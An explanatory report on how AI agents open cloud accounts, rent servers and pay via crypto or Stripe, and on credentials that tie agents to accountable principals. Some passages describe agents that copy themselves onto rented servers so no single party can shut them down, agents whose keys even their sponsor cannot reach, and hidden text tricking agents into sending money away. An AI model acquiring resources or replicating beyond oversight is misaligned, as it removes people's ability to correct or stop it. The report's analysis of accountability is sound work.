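Hughes also described an agent that turns a $5 task into a $400 bill by repeating a failed request all night, with a charge each time. Cloudflare's safeguards against overspending are that the agent never receives the card number and that Stripe caps what each provider can charge. The default cap is below $400, so Hughes's case would require a higher cap or at least four providers. Cloudflare suggests that users who raise the cap set budget alerts, but an alert doesn't stop the spending.

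Hughes wanted further protections, including a hard budget for each run, audit logs and a way to stop the agent quickly. He also wanted "idempotency keys", labels that let a payment system recognise a repeated request and charge only once. Stripe's newer product doesn't yet let platforms supply these labels. If a platform gets no reply to a purchase request, Stripe tells it to check what happened and get the user's approval before trying again. That should prevent a duplicate charge, but it requires the user to step in, which the protocol was supposed to make unnecessary.

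Stopping an agent is also harder than it should be. Stripe's terms make the user solely responsible for ending the agent's authority. If the user removes a service, Stripe's tool shuts it down but leaves the old credentials in the file on the user's machine. Disconnecting a provider doesn't guarantee that the provider cancels its token either. A user who wants to be sure has to replace the credentials or confirm with the provider that they no longer work.

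Another commenter said sarcastically that having to register domains by hand had been holding back his fraud. Cloudflare's announcement deals with overspending and doesn't discuss dishonest users. The best argument for the arrangement is that a fraudster must still sign in to Stripe and provide a payment method. That leaves a trail, though someone with a stolen card and a new email address might manage both.

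A commenter also complained that the hosting company Fly.io used to open accounts for its users with Sentry, another software service, and that users could reach these accounts only through Fly.io. If accounts opened by agents worked the same way, the accountable customer might be unable to close his own account. Stripe's tool has a command that opens the provider's dashboard, which suggests that users can deal with the provider directly.

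According to InfoQ, no other major cloud provider offered anything comparable at the time. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all required a person to create the account. Demand from agents is likely to put pressure on providers to change that requirement. Banna reports in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that agents make 70 percent of the requests for certain resources through Stripe's command-line tool.

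### An hour without a customer

On 19 June 2026, Cloudflare added temporary accounts, which an agent can open without anyone signing in anywhere. Cloudflare deletes the account after 60 minutes unless a person claims it. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque explain in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* that agents increasingly work with no person present, so an agent that meets a sign-up page gets stuck and may go to a competitor. Agents also work by trial and error, so they need a cheap place to test what they build.

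When an agent that isn't signed in tries to publish a program with Cloudflare's tool, the tool prints a message about the temporary option. The agent repeats the command with that option and receives an account, an access token and a link for claiming the account. The tool also prints a notice that continuing means accepting Cloudflare's terms. The sample prompt in Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* instructs the agent not to ask questions, so the person who typed the prompt might never see the notice.

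Cloudflare limits what the agent can do with the account. The agent can run small web programs but can't rent a server with an AI chip. It can store up to 1,000 website files of 5 MiB each and have one database of up to 100 MB. Cloudflare also limits how quickly anyone can create such accounts, and may reject requests that fail its abuse checks.

Before it opens an account, Cloudflare requires the applicant to complete a calculation called a "proof of work". The applicant receives a random number and applies a standard scrambling function, SHA-256, to it over and over. Each result is the input for the next step, so the work can't be split among several machines. Cloudflare's example has 8,000 segments of 2,000 steps, or 16 million steps, which a computer doing 2 million a second would finish in 8 seconds. The added computing time would slow down someone who wanted a hundred thousand accounts,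 but the calculation doesn't identify the applicant, and software is better suited to it than a person.

The customer is hard to identify during that hour. The request that creates the account has no field for a name or an email address. If the freelancer told the agent to publish something, the firm or the freelancer is probably the customer under the law of agency, but Cloudflare has no record of either. If nobody told it to, there may be no customer. Other platforms can also offer temporary accounts to their users, but they must first have the user accept Cloudflare's terms. In that case the platform may know who the user is, even though Cloudflare doesn't.

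A person becomes the customer by claiming the account after the agent has acted. They open the link, sign in to Cloudflare or create an account, and take over whatever the agent built. Cloudflare warns that anyone with the link can do this, so the claimant may be a stranger who found the link in a log, or a front who claims accounts for a fee. It is not obvious that even an honest claimant should answer for what the agent did before the claim.

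If nobody claims the account, the agent can request another, within the limits on new accounts. An investigator who came three months later, as the FBI does in Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's example, would depend on whatever logs Cloudflare had kept.

This may be a reasonable risk for small programs that disappear within the hour. The 2024 proposal would probably not have allowed it, since it covered free trials and required providers to establish whether every prospective customer was a US person. InfoQ (2026) quotes a founder, Ronald Simons, who thinks temporary credentials solve the immediate problem of publishing software but don't settle who will own and be responsible for what agents build over time.

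Cloudflare is also working towards supporting auth.md, an open protocol from the identity company WorkOS that lets agents register with online services by following instructions in a file each service publishes. WorkOS describes one method in which the agent's provider vouches for the user with no human involvement, and another in which the user confirms a one-time code. WorkOS's *Agent Registration* adds an anonymous method, which creates an identity with no user attached and lets the agent attach one later. Each service decides which methods to accept, so the protocol could support strict identification or almost none. In late August 2026, Cloudflare's *auth.md* still told agents not to try any of these methods with Cloudflare and directed them to other routes, including temporary accounts.

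### Wallets and names for agents

On 4 August 2026 Cloudflare announced wallets for agents and a naming system to go with them. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Issues AI Agents a Wallet and Identity* (2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, as saying that when an agent turns up, "you need to know who sent it". He promised a link from the agent to the person or organisation that owns it.

According to Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, the owner of a Cloudflare account will hold an Account Wallet and create Virtual Wallets for agents. The wallets will hold stablecoins, crypto tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar, and pay through x402, a protocol for attaching payments to web requests. The owner can set an allowance, a maximum for each transaction and a list of permitted merchants. An agent with $10 in its wallet can try many services that cost a few cents each, but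 a person must approve anything above its allowance. Unlike Stripe's limit, this allowance would cap the agent's total spending from that wallet across all merchants.

The name is a web address under cloudflare.pay. A research agent might use research.example.cloudflare.pay, which would show a merchant which organisation it belongs to. The name is optional, and Roberts (2026), in *Cloudflare just launched a permanent ID tool and wallet for AI shopping*, notes that users can stay pseudonymous. Papper compares unidentified agents to people who hide their location with a VPN. He thinks they aren't necessarily untrustworthy but have to do more to prove themselves, and that each merchant can decide whether to deal with them. An agent acting without permission would have good reason to omit its name, so the system would mostly identify agents whose owners are willing to be identified.

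Most of this was still a plan in August. At launch, users could only reserve a name, and on 19 August Cloudflare's documentation still described payments as a future feature. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) reports existing complaints of squatting, in which people claim names that others would expect to own. If a stranger can reserve a company's name, a merchant can use the name to recognise a returning account, but not to confirm that the account belongs to the company.

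InfoQ also objects that the spending controls apply to single payments, not to sequences of them. An agent could get everything it needs for a spam campaign by renting hosting, registering a domain and buying a list of email addresses, each for a small sum from a permitted merchant. The owner's rules would allow each purchase, and Cloudflare leaves detecting the combination to the software built on top.

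A merchant who wanted to complain about such a campaign might know only that the agent had paid. Cloudflare could identify the account behind the wallet, because every Virtual Wallet belongs to an account. But if an agent had opened that account through Stripe Projects, Cloudflare might have little more than a name and an email address from Stripe.

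## Servers paid for from a crypto wallet, with no named account holder

An ordinary crypto wallet, unlike Cloudflare's planned wallets, doesn't need to be linked to an account. It is software that holds secret keys, and anyone who has the keys can spend the money. An agent with its own wallet can buy a server from any seller that takes crypto, and the seller may never learn anyone's name.

### How an x402 payment works

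The web's HTTP standard has reserved reply code 402 for "Payment Required" since 1997, but for decades there was no standard way to use it. In May 2025 the crypto exchange Coinbase published one, called x402. Spark's vendor guide *x402* and Cloudflare's documentation describe how a payment works. Suppose the testing firm's agent holds USDC in a wallet. USDC is a stablecoin that the company Circle issues and redeems for dollars.

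1. The agent sends a seller an ordinary web request for an hour on a server.
2. The seller's system replies with code 402, the price of $2, the tokens it accepts and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer $2 to that address and repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. A "facilitator", usually a separate company, checks the signature for the seller and submits the transfer to the blockchain. It never holds the money.
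5. The seller confirms the payment and gives the agent access to the server.

A provider that bills a card at the end of the month needs to know whom to pursue if the card fails. With x402, the provider gets the money in advance, so if the agent stops paying, the provider can turn off the server and is owed nothing. This removes most of the commercial reason for identifying customers, though the provider may still want to know who they are in case someone misuses the server.

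The firm also gets some protection from a runaway bill, because an agent with an empty wallet can't buy anything until it earns more or somebody refills the wallet.

### What the seller learns

According to Cloudflare, an x402 customer needs only a wallet, not an account, credentials or a session token. The seller learns the wallet's address and that someone with the keys approved the payment, and it can log the IP address the request came from. Under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, the wallet address would have met the requirement to record the means of payment, but the seller would still have had to find out whose wallet it was.

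The seller doesn't learn whether a person or a program signed the payment, or whether the firm wanted the server. To the seller, a thief with the firm's keys would look like the firm's agent. An agent that nobody authorised could buy a server if it had money, without a stolen token or a person to pose as the customer.

The seller also can't assume that two wallet addresses belong to two customers. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments made on the Base blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026. The blockchain doesn't record who controls a wallet, so the study used indirect evidence, such as wallets first funded from the same source. About 85 percent of the payments stayed within a single wallet or a group of linked wallets. On the Solana blockchain, one funder had supplied the first money for 57 percent of the 227,133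 wallets that made payments, so a seller who counted each wallet as a separate customer could overcount by more than 100,000.

Much of this traffic seems to have little to do with agents buying things. Spark repeats Coinbase's report of 165 million payments, about $50 million in volume and 69,000 active agents by April 2026. Ling and colleagues could show only $187,861 in payments to services in Coinbase's public catalogue from payers outside the seller's own group of wallets. They think the genuine total could be as high as $20.3 million, because some payments within a group may reflect real business and many legitimate sellers may not be in the catalogue.

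Servers can account for only a small part of the market. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base over 30 days, worth $639,049. The average payment was about 5.5 cents, which would buy less than two minutes on the $2-an-hour server. If all the money had gone on such servers, it would have kept about 444 running for the month. That is a small number for cloud computing, but it would be plenty for an agent trying to keep copies of itself running.

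### Conway and the Automaton

In February 2026, Conway Research attracted attention by selling servers specifically to AI agents. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) describes a marketplace for Linux servers and access to AI models, where customers pay in stablecoins and need no account, KYC check or human registration. Conway's founder, who uses the name Sigil, also released the Automaton, an agent meant to rent these servers and pay for them from its own earnings.

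In *Automaton*, Conway Research describes how its agent is supposed to work. When the agent first starts, it generates a wallet and uses the keys to get access to Conway's systems. It then follows an initial instruction from its creator and looks for ways to earn money. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper AI model and drops less important tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. If it does well, it can rent a server for a copy of itself, give the copy a wallet with some starting money, and write the copy's first instruction.

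Conway's description includes a human at several points, although it advertises all this as happening "without needing a human". The setup program asks for a name, an initial instruction and the creator's wallet address. The creator can read the agent's logs, add money and inspect every change the agent makes to its own code. Conway also says it tracks which agent produced which copy, so an investigator might be able to trace a copy back to the first agent and its creator's wallet address, though the address alone would not reveal the creator's name.

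There is little independent evidence for the larger claims. Christopher wrote on 20 February that nobody had yet verified whether Conway could deliver servers at any meaningful scale. Five days later, *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course, is Automaton's Web4 experiment a dangerous game?* (Nancy, 2026) reported more than 18,000 registered agents. Registration doesn't show that an agent earned anything, or even that it ran for long. The article also says that community members launched a token named CONWAY, whose market value briefly exceeded $11 million and then fell sharply.

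One early user's server disappeared from Conway's dashboard, and they couldn't buy credits through the website. They ran the agent on their own computer instead and funded it with USDC from Coinbase. Anyone looking for the person behind that agent could have started with Coinbase.

Sigil said Conway was expanding and had bought more physical servers. But there appears to be no independent report since February of how many automatons are still running, or whether any covered its costs for long.

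Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, also objected to the project in principle. He argued that people should not lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI, because this makes it harder to notice and correct what an AI system is doing. According to Nancy, he also said that these supposedly sovereign agents mostly depend on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Supporters replied that the crypto industry needs more odd experiments, including ones that fail. Christopher partly agreed with both sides and wanted people to test the idea in controlled settings.

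OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*, an unsigned post on a crypto exchange's website, points out that anyone can copy the Automaton's code but that Conway runs the servers, the payment system and the access to models. Requests to a model go through Conway, which holds the access keys, so the model's developer would see Conway as its customer. So would whoever sold Conway the physical servers. If Conway is an American company, the 2024 proposal would have made it responsible for identifying the people behind its foreign customers. The Department hasn't made the proposal binding, so Conway can sell to a wallet without identifying who is behind it.

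### Whether an agent could support itself

Conway was trying to build what Qu and colleagues call a self-sovereign agent. By their definition, it must have four properties:

- **Operational independence:** it carries out tasks without human oversight in real time.
- **Resource autonomy:** it obtains and spends enough to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
- **Persistence:** it can move or copy itself, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
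- **Adaptation:** it changes its methods when its surroundings change.

An automaton that earned enough to cover its own running costs would have the first two properties. It would only weakly meet the third as long as it and its copies all ran on Conway's servers, because Conway could turn them off. Qu and colleagues treat this as an intermediate stage.

They also list four obstacles, including a lack of evidence that agents can support themselves for long. In some tests agents earn enough to cover their costs, but the tests usually give them one isolated task at a time. An agent in business would have to find work continuously and deal with several platforms. Qu and colleagues cite an AI model that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. At that rate, the agent that earned about $200 in a week from blog posts would have had about $32 left for everything else.

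Online platforms also try to keep automated accounts out. They check identities, set puzzles meant to be hard for software, and ban accounts that break their rules. x402 makes it easier for an agent to spend money, but it doesn't help much if the platforms where the agent could earn money accept only human freelancers.

The other two obstacles concern the agent's reliability. Someone could trick the agent into sending its money away by hiding instructions in text it reads. The agent must also keep adjusting its methods as prices, rules and the available work change, and those adjustments could make it worse. Qu and colleagues note that most existing agents with their own wallets have a single source of income, typically issuing meme coins, which are joke crypto tokens.

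Agents are further along in spending money than in earning it. Alby, a company that makes a bitcoin wallet, reported an experiment in which one agent used bitcoin to rent a server for a second agent. Alby has an interest in showing that its product is useful to agents, but the experiment is still decent evidence that an agent can complete the purchase. Because humans set up and funded it, it doesn't show that an agent can do without a sponsor. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) makes a similar claim for a program that pays for its copies' servers in bitcoin.

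A sponsor might also launch an agent that they can no longer control. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper, describes agents that create their keys inside protected hardware, so that nobody, including the sponsor, can extract them. If such an agent runs out of money, anyone can revive it by sending more. The sponsor might be easy to identify but unable to stop the agent or empty its wallet.

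### Following the money to a person

Suppose the freelancer buys $100 of USDC on an exchange and sends it to the testing agent's wallet. The agent rents a server, and somebody later complains that the server attacked a website. The seller has no name on file, but it can give an investigator the wallet's address. The blockchain is public, so the investigator can see that the $100 came from an exchange, and the exchange can name the freelancer if the law requires it to.

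Ling and colleagues traced the first money in three wallets to the exchanges Binance and Gate. In November 2025, the wallets made about 27 million payments, almost all of them to themselves, and then stopped within the same two seconds. Ling and colleagues did not try to identify anyone behind the wallets, but the exchanges presumably have records of the customers who withdrew the money.

The trail can also mislead. Some companies manage wallets for many users' agents and fund them all from one pool, so the blockchain leads to the company, and only its internal records can show which user was involved. Anyone can send money to a wallet without the owner's consent, so a stranger might appear among the funders. As with the parent company's card, whoever bought the USDC may not be the principal.

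An agent that pays for its servers from its own earnings has no recent funder to find, so it may help to follow its profits instead. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that makes copies of itself. Each copy could keep its own earnings, all the copies could share a wallet with the developer, or each could keep a private wallet and pay the developer a share of its surplus. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to come first, since developers want the money. If so, the first successful agents may be easier to trace than later ones, because the developer will eventually want to turn the crypto into dollars or euros.

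A provider or token issuer can sometimes stop an agent without finding the person behind it. As Qu and colleagues write, nobody can disable a crypto wallet at the level of the underlying protocol, but Circle can block the wallet's address from sending or receiving USDC. An agent whose only money was USDC in that wallet could then no longer pay for its server, and an honest owner would have a reason to contact Circle. Qu and colleagues also suggest freezing or seizing an agent's funds after it causes harm.

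Freezing only works if someone identifies the right address before the agent moves its money. It also doesn't work for bitcoin, which has no issuer, so it wouldn't have stopped the agent in Alby's experiment. A facilitator could refuse to process payments from a suspicious address. This might work well for x402, since Ling and colleagues found that one facilitator handled 64 percent of the payments on Base, but sellers can use a different facilitator or submit payments themselves.

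### Who has to check identities

Exchanges have the clearest duties. In the United States, a company that exchanges crypto for customers is normally a money transmitter under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main law against money laundering. It must register with FinCEN, verify its customers' identities and report suspicious activity. In the European Union, exchanges need authorisation under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) and must identify their customers under anti-money-laundering law.

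EU exchanges must also record the sender and recipient of each transfer, whatever its size. If a customer sends more than €1,000 to a wallet that no exchange or similar company manages, the exchange must assess whether the customer controls that wallet. The freelancer's $100 is far below this threshold, as are the likely running costs of many agents. The exchange would know the freelancer's name but might not find out that the recipient was an agent.

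Stablecoin issuers have similar duties, but towards fewer people. FinCEN generally treats a company that issues and redeems stablecoins as a money transmitter. The GENIUS Act, a US law passed in July 2025, also requires licensed issuers to run a customer identification programme and be able to block unlawful transactions. It takes effect on 18 January 2027 at the latest. In the EU, only banks and electronic-money institutions may issue stablecoins pegged to a single official currency, and both must identify their customers.

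A stablecoin issuer's customers are mostly exchanges and other businesses that buy the coins from it directly. A person who gets USDC from an exchange doesn't normally become a customer of Circle, its issuer, and neither does an agent that earns it. The issuer can therefore freeze an agent's money without knowing whose agent it is.

Server providers generally have no know-your-customer (KYC) duty. FinCEN doesn't regard a business as a money transmitter merely because it accepts crypto for its own services, and the EU's anti-money-laundering rules don't require cloud providers to identify customers. An American provider must still avoid dealing with anyone under economic sanctions, but no general rule requires it to find out who owns a wallet before renting out a server.

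Facilitators are harder to classify. They pass on signed payments without holding the money, which probably keeps them outside the American definition of a money transmitter. Their status in the EU is less certain, because MiCA also covers companies that transfer crypto on behalf of clients. The person who funds the wallet has no duty to check anyone's identity, though they may be liable for what the agent does.

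These rules place most identity checks where people exchange ordinary money for crypto. The freelancer goes through a check when he buys the $100 of USDC. An agent that earns USDC from one stranger and spends it on a server from another might never go through one.

### Proof that there is a human

Some sellers might accept proof that a real person is behind each agent, without knowing who it is. World scans people's irises to confirm that they are human and have not registered before. Its AgentKit lets a person who has passed the scan extend this proof, called a World ID, to an agent. Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility* reports that World is working with Coinbase on the launch and that AgentKit connects to x402. A seller could then require both a payment and proof of a unique human.

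Requiring a unique human for each registration and allowing each person only one agent could be useful against people who create huge numbers of agents. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.6 million registered agents in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers from the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in Moltbook's database, or one for every 94 agents. One of the researchers said he had directed his own agent to register a million users. Under a one-agent limit, those 17,000 people could have registered at most 17,000 agents.

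A seller of servers could set a similar limit. If it allowed three servers per person, an agent that wanted to run a hundred copies there would need proofs from 34 people. This would slow an agent trying to make copies faster than others can remove them. The limit works because the seller can recognise when several agents rely on the same person's proof, even if each agent has a different wallet. But an agent could go to a seller that doesn't set a limit.

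Confirming that a unique human is behind an agent is not enough to hold that person accountable. The seller could refuse further business from someone whose agent attacked a website, but couldn't bill them, sue them or give their name to the police. World presents this anonymity as an advantage, since a site can confirm that there is a unique human "without needing to know who that human is". That reasonably protects the privacy of someone who uses an agent to read articles or post on a forum, but the victim of an attack would probably object to it.

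The person whose World ID is used might also have little to do with the agent. People could sell the use of their World IDs to an agent with money, much as a human front sells the use of an account. Even if the proof were honest, the compute seller couldn't tell from it whether that person had authorised the purchase.

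## Credentials that show whom an agent acts for and what it may buy

World ID can show that a unique human is behind an agent, but it doesn't provide the person's name or a record of what they allowed. A delegation credential is meant to supply both. It is a signed record, which the principal can cancel, that a named principal has authorised an agent to do certain things within set limits. If the testing firm's agent presented one when requesting a server, the provider could see the firm's name and check the limits before starting the machine. Much of the later work builds on two proposals, one for identifying agents and one for recording what they may do.

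### An ID for each running agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user and one history. The firm's agent would be one instance, and another customer's session with the same product would be a different one, even if both used the same model. Two instances can behave quite differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker takes one over.

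Each ID would contain an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which are any other facts that might help someone dealing with the instance. Chan and colleagues give four kinds of attribute:

- behaviour, such as earlier incidents involving the instance
- properties, such as the results of safety tests
- context, such as the standing instructions the system runs under
- relationships, such as which other instance created this one

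They compare this to an aircraft's tail number, which links a particular plane to its maintenance and accident records. The identifiers already in use are less specific. An access token usually identifies a user or a device, and only to the service that accepts it. A program can include an AI system's name in its requests, but an impostor can use the same name.

The relationships recorded in an ID would matter most for agents that create other agents. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a user tells an instance to run an influence campaign, and it creates many more instances that each target one person. If every ID links back to the instance that created it, an investigator who finds one of them can trace it back to the first. This would also work for an agent that rents servers for copies of itself, as long as the copies have IDs.

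Chan and colleagues thought it might be appropriate to include the user's identity in an ID only in high-stakes settings, and that perhaps only government authorities should see it. These limits would protect the freelancer's privacy, but a provider could receive a genuine ID and still not know who its customer was.

The provider also needs a reason to trust the ID. An attacker might alter it in transit, forge one in the issuer's name, or attach somebody else's genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures deal with the first two attacks. Preventing the third requires a secure link between the ID and the agent's messages, and even with all these protections, the provider has to trust the issuer.

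The company that sells the subscription and runs the firm's agent is the natural issuer of its ID, and Chan and colleagues explore an implementation designed for such companies. Someone who runs an agent on their own machine would have to issue the ID themselves, which would give a stranger little reassurance. Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, in which services might slow down agents without IDs but would still serve them. A provider that followed this advice would still rent a server to an anonymous agent, perhaps after a delay.

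### Tokens for the user, the agent and the permission

An ID describes an agent but doesn't show that anyone authorised it to buy a server. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds this authorisation by extending two existing standards, OAuth and OpenID Connect. OAuth handles permission, and Cloudflare uses it to ask for access to a user's existing account. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the user is, and many sites use it to let people sign in with an account from another site. The company that confirms the user's identity is called the OpenID provider.

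The design uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token contains information about the user, exactly as in an ordinary sign-in. The OpenID provider issues it.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and may describe its abilities, its limitations and its relationships to other AI systems.
- The delegation token authorises the agent to act for the user. The user signs it, and it refers to the other two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different user or agent. It should also include an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether the user has cancelled it.

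In the running example, the freelancer would sign in to the OpenID provider, register the agent and sign a delegation token. The subscription seller could register the agent automatically when creating it. A server provider that receives the tokens can confirm that the permission came from the user and was given to that agent. Stripe's assurance to Cloudflare covers only the signed-in user.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a related proposal, includes a sample token for an email assistant. The token names the AI model, the company behind it, the person who delegated the task, and the purpose. It permits the assistant to read and draft emails and view a calendar, but not to send anything, and it expires after 24 hours.

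South and colleagues prefer to write the limits in a delegation token as fixed rules about resources, which ordinary software can enforce even if the agent is misled. A sentence such as "rent whatever the tests need, but nothing too expensive" would be easiest to write, but they think plain language is too ambiguous to be the only safeguard, and an attacker's text might persuade the agent to ignore it. An AI system could translate the user's sentence into fixed rules, which the user would check before signing.

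The firm's sentence might become the rule "servers only, from this provider, up to $100". This rule is easy to enforce, but it doesn't cover whether the tests needed a server at all. South and colleagues accept that fixed rules are better at limiting resources than at describing open-ended tasks. The agent could ask the freelancer about doubtful cases, but people who get too many requests tend to approve them without reading.

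### From the firm to a helper agent

Suppose that on Monday at 9 a.m. the firm authorises its main agent to spend $100 with one provider over the next week. On Tuesday at 9 a.m. the main agent passes $20 of this to a helper agent, for one day, to run a batch of tests. There are now two credentials:

| Field | Firm to main agent | Main agent to helper |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Testing firm | Testing firm |
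| Actor | Main agent | Helper agent, on behalf of the main agent |
| Scope | Rent servers from one provider | Rent a test server from the same provider |
| Budget | $100 | $20, counted against the $100 |
| Expiry | The following Monday, 9 a.m. | Wednesday, 9 a.m. |
| Signed by | Testing firm | Main agent |

The principal is the same in both credentials, because the helper is still acting for the firm. If a server costs $2 an hour, the helper can buy ten hours with its $20, and the main agent can buy 40 hours with the remaining $80.

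*AI Identity*, a survey of standards and research (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), gives the basic rule that each handover in such chains must narrow the permitted actions. Without this rule, the main agent could get around its own spending limit by creating a helper with a $1,000 budget and having it do the buying. The rule also limits the damage if someone tricks the main agent, because that agent can't pass on more authority than the firm gave it.

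The provider has to count everything the main agent's helpers spend against the firm's original $100, because making each credential narrower than the one before doesn't cap total spending. The main agent could give ten helpers credentials for $20 each, which together would allow $200 of spending. A single provider can keep this count. If the $100 covered several providers, they would need a shared running total, or the firm would have to divide the money between them in advance.

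Suppose the helper now asks for five hours on a server, at a cost of $10. The provider could check the chain as follows:

1. It checks the firm's signature on the first credential, using a public key that it obtained from the OpenID provider or when the firm opened its account.
2. It confirms that the first credential names the main agent's key, and that this key signed the second credential.
3. It compares the two credentials. The principal must be the same, and the second can't have a wider scope, a larger budget or a later expiry time.
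4. It sends the helper a fresh random number to sign, which shows that the helper holds the key named in the second credential.
5. It checks that neither credential has expired and that nobody has cancelled either of them.
6. It sets aside $10 from both budgets, then starts the server.

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the identity company ChainIT, points out that two requests can break a spending limit if they arrive at the same moment. Suppose the helper sends two requests at once, each for six hours at a total cost of $12. If the provider compares both with the $20 budget before recording either, it will approve $24. Setting aside $12 for the first request prevents this, because only $8 remains and the second request fails.

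Much of this chain exists only as a design. According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth 2.0 handles a single handover well, but there is no standard in use for checking a chain of several handovers. One OAuth extension has an "act" field that names whoever is acting for the user and can also list earlier actors, but services shouldn't use those earlier actors to decide on access. A provider that relied on this field alone could see that the main agent was involved, but would not have checked what that agent had authority to pass on.

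Many companies haven't yet adopted the first credential. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9 percent of organisations treat agents as having identities of their own, while 45.6 percent run them on shared keys. When several agents share a key, the provider can't tell which of them sent a request, so it can't apply a separate limit to each.

### Cancelling a credential

The simplest way to end an agent's authority is to let it expire. The helper's credential stops working on Wednesday morning even if everyone has forgotten about it. If the firm closes, there may be nobody left to cancel the credential, so a short expiry time would be the only dependable limit on an agent without a current principal.

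Cancelling a credential early only works if the provider finds out. The provider could check the address in the delegation token before every purchase, which gives a current answer but delays the sale and fails if the address is offline. Or it could keep a copy of the list of cancelled credentials and update it regularly. Blackburn and colleagues would choose based on risk, using a recent copy for small routine payments and a live check for large or unusual ones.

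The delay can be expensive. If the provider updated its list once an hour and the firm cancelled just after an update, the main agent could run forty servers for the rest of the hour and spend nearly all of its remaining $80. The budget, rather than the cancellation, would limit the loss.

Cancelling the firm's credential must also end the helper's authority, which depends on that credential. The provider in the example would notice the cancellation because it checks both credentials. A provider that checked only the helper's credential would keep serving the helper until Wednesday.

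Cancelling a credential prevents new purchases, but it doesn't necessarily stop a server that is already running. The provider would have to shut the server down when the credential ends, or at least refuse to extend the rental. It would also have to cancel any access token it had given the agent for controlling the server, because the token is a separate secret from the credential.

### Payment mandates and absent users

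A delegation credential sets the general limits on what an agent may do. A payment mandate records the purchase that the user authorised. Google published a system of such mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. The first version had three kinds, all of them signed so that anyone can detect later changes:

- An intent mandate describes what the user wants and on what conditions, such as which sellers are acceptable and when the permission expires.
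- A cart mandate lists the exact items and the price.
- A payment mandate informs the bank or card network that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

If the freelancer is at his desk when the agent finds a server, the provider signs an offer of, say, ten hours for $20, and the freelancer reads it and signs the cart mandate. If somebody changed the price to $30 afterwards, the signatures would no longer match. The signatures are therefore good evidence that he approved this particular purchase, which neither a valid card nor an access token can show.

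If the user won't be there to approve the purchase, he signs an intent mandate before he goes home. It might allow one server with an AI chip, for no more than $20, before 9 a.m. on Wednesday. At 3 a.m. the agent finds an offer that fits and buys it without waking him. A seller that isn't sure it can meet the conditions can ask for the user to come back and confirm.

The mandate then shows what the freelancer asked for, but he never saw the offer. In a dispute, somebody would have to decide whether the server matched his description. A price limit is easy to check, but it is much harder to check whether a server was "suitable for our tests". Google's first version included a plain-language description in the intent mandate, so South and colleagues' warning about ambiguity applies to it too.

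Hourly rental also fits awkwardly with a mandate for an exact purchase, because nobody knows the final price of a server until it is shut down. The provider could sell fixed blocks of time, as in this example, and ask for a new mandate when a block runs out. That would protect the firm from paying for a server left running, but it might stop the firm's tests halfway through.

A signature doesn't stop anyone from using the same mandate twice. In a 2026 security analysis of Google's protocol, Lan and colleagues examined what can happen when software retries a failed request or sends several at once. A valid mandate may reach the payment system a second time (a replay) or end up attached to a different transaction. If a provider accepted the freelancer's $20 mandate twice, he would be charged $40, and both charges would carry his genuine signature.

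To fix this, they propose that the payment system mark each mandate as used and tie it to one transaction with a fresh number that soon expires. In their simulations, the two measures stopped different attacks, so a payment system needs both.

ChainIT's design is stricter. A person approves a digital fingerprint of the whole transaction, including the payer, the payee, the amount and the fees. The system then issues a credential that works once, for that transaction only. The agent can propose payments within its limits but never holds the keys to the account, and a new payee requires a person's approval. This would stop an agent from taking the firm's business to an unknown server seller on its own. But if the freelancer's usual provider had no chips free at 3 a.m., the agent would have to wait for the freelancer to approve a new one. Blackburn and colleagues, whose company has an interest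 in selling the system, describe how it should work but don't report a test of it.

### What the standards bodies have done

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a project on agent identity in February 2026. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked companies and researchers how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to connect its actions to a human's approval. They also asked how to keep an agent's access to a minimum when nobody can fully predict what it will need. They proposed building on existing standards, including OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, which gives identities to running programs.

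Booth and colleagues planned to focus their project on agents inside companies and left "external agents from untrusted sources" for possible later work. Their approach would help the testing firm control its own agent, but the provider has to deal with agents that belong to strangers.

The concept paper drew more than 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). One was *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) from SpruceID, which makes digital identity software. SpruceID wants authorisation policies to be signed documents that different systems can check independently. An agent that needs more authority would send a self-contained request that somebody could review later. If the firm's agent requested forty servers, it would have to explain why. SpruceID would also let another authorised agent approve such requests, so a person might not see the request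 for servers until the firm was billed.

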